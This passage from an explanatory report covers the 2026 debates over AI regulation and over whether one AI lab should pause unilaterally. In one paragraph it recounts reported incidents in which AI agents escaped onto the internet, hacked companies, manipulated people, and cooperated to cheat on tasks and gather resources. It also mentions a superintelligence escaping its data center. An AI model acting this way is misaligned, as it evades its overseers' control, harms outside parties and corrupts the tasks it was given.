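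None of this stops anyone from training a larger model. A company could sincerely promise to keep its AI under human control and then fail, which is the outcome the proponents expect. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but asked every country to halt the most dangerous work immediately, particularly work on AIs that improve themselves. Such a halt would go further than the declaration but would still let companies make their models stronger in other ways.

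President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI at the same meeting. A week earlier, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had reported that fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for his next meeting with President Xi. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (2026) reports that he also ordered federal agencies to start calling AI "super intelligence". *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the accord is only "morally binding". It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish them.

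On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). This opposition is currently the most serious political obstacle to the MIRI agreement, which cannot start without the United States.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each set up a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model but would not set binding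 safety standards for developers to meet beforehand. None had become law by early December.

These bills would cover one country, and none would ban work toward superintelligence outright. Approval before release would also come too late for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's fears, because a misaligned superintelligence could escape from its makers' data center before they applied for approval. But a regulator with evaluators inside the companies would give the United States some of the knowledge and legal powers it would need to join a halt.

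### The proponents' response

Yudkowsky and Soares did not treat the autumn's warnings as a victory. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's anniversary, they offered readers a thousand free electronic copies of the book and wrote that they needed "all hands on deck". They recalled that Congressman Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress in January, but most of their review of the year was about AIs that had escaped their developers' control.

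They wrote that OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May and were hacking other companies by July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Large groups of OpenAI's agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The public learned only in August that the attack on Hugging Face was much worse than OpenAI had first suggested.

The incidents support the proponents' claim that developers do not reliably control their AIs. They also fit the Mechanize founders' view that AIs will cause fixable trouble long before any could take over, since the agents of 2026 caused trouble and humanity survived. Yudkowsky would answer that this does not show what a stronger AI would do, and the incidents cannot settle that question.

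Soares asked in his Zeteo essay why the companies did not just stop if they were so worried. People who agreed with him about the danger spent much of the autumn arguing over whether one company should stop.

### Whether one laboratory should stop first

Scott Alexander started the argument with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that companies and countries that take alignment seriously should stop building advanced AI even if they expect others to continue, and that employees who take it seriously should quit.

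Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it will probably not happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on Plan C, in which AI development continues and the companies that care most about alignment stay ahead. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, these careful companies race to get as large a lead as they can. When their AI is about to become dangerous, they agree on a pause among themselves, use the lead to make one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stop now, nobody will be able to do this.

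Like the remedy that MIRI abandoned, Plan C relies on a careful project whose lead is longer than the time it takes to align its AI. If the lead is six months and alignment takes a year, both plans fail. Under Plan C, however, the project need not use its AI to shut down everyone else, though Alexander argued in 2022 that good people with an AI able to do that should use it.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and that people need to prepare for that. But in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also doubts that calls to stop do much harm to Plan C, and expects reasonable ones to help it. He says people who quit and raise the alarm obviously get attention. The events of September support this, since a single resignation helped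 start the public debate in which three rival chief executives called for a slowdown. But the White House accord that followed shows that such attention may achieve little.

The disagreement depends heavily on how likely Plan C is to work. Let $a$ be the chance of a successful global pause and $c$ the chance of surviving without one. If a successful pause guarantees survival, the overall chance is

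$$a+(1-a)c$$

Suppose $a$ is 5% and $c$ is 20%, which makes the total 24%. If campaigning for laboratories to stop raises $a$ to 10% but lowers $c$ to 15%, the total falls to 23.5%, so the campaign does slightly more harm than good. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might put $c$ at 2%, for a total of about 7%. The same rise in $a$ would bring that total to 10% even if the campaign ruined Plan C completely. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people who both want a global pause can disagree about whether Anthropic's staff should resign.

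Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop training more capable models and invite others to do the same. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with others. Its researchers would move to alignment and to products based on existing models. If no other company joined, it would resume training.

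This limits what the company risks. If it has a six-month lead, pauses for three months and gets no response, it resumes with a three-month lead. But rivals might wait for it to resume, especially if it has announced that it will. Irving also doubts that it is always easier to get a company to promise to pause once others do than to get it to pause. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

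Buterin objects to Plan C for a different reason. He admires Alexander's older essays, which urged people to prefer methods that favor those who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone. Racing is the second kind of method, because every company and country can tell itself that it is the responsible one and must get there first. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he too prefers cooperation. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most committed to alignment.

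The proponents have long argued that if one developer stopped, another would carry on, so their own reasoning gives only limited support for a laboratory stopping alone. MIRI says that even a halt across the entire leading country would most likely be insufficient. The proponents think a laboratory's stopping is useful mainly if it makes governments more willing to stop the rest.

International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei thought the United States should pause only if China did too. He called the chances of that "very low" but added that "we should try".
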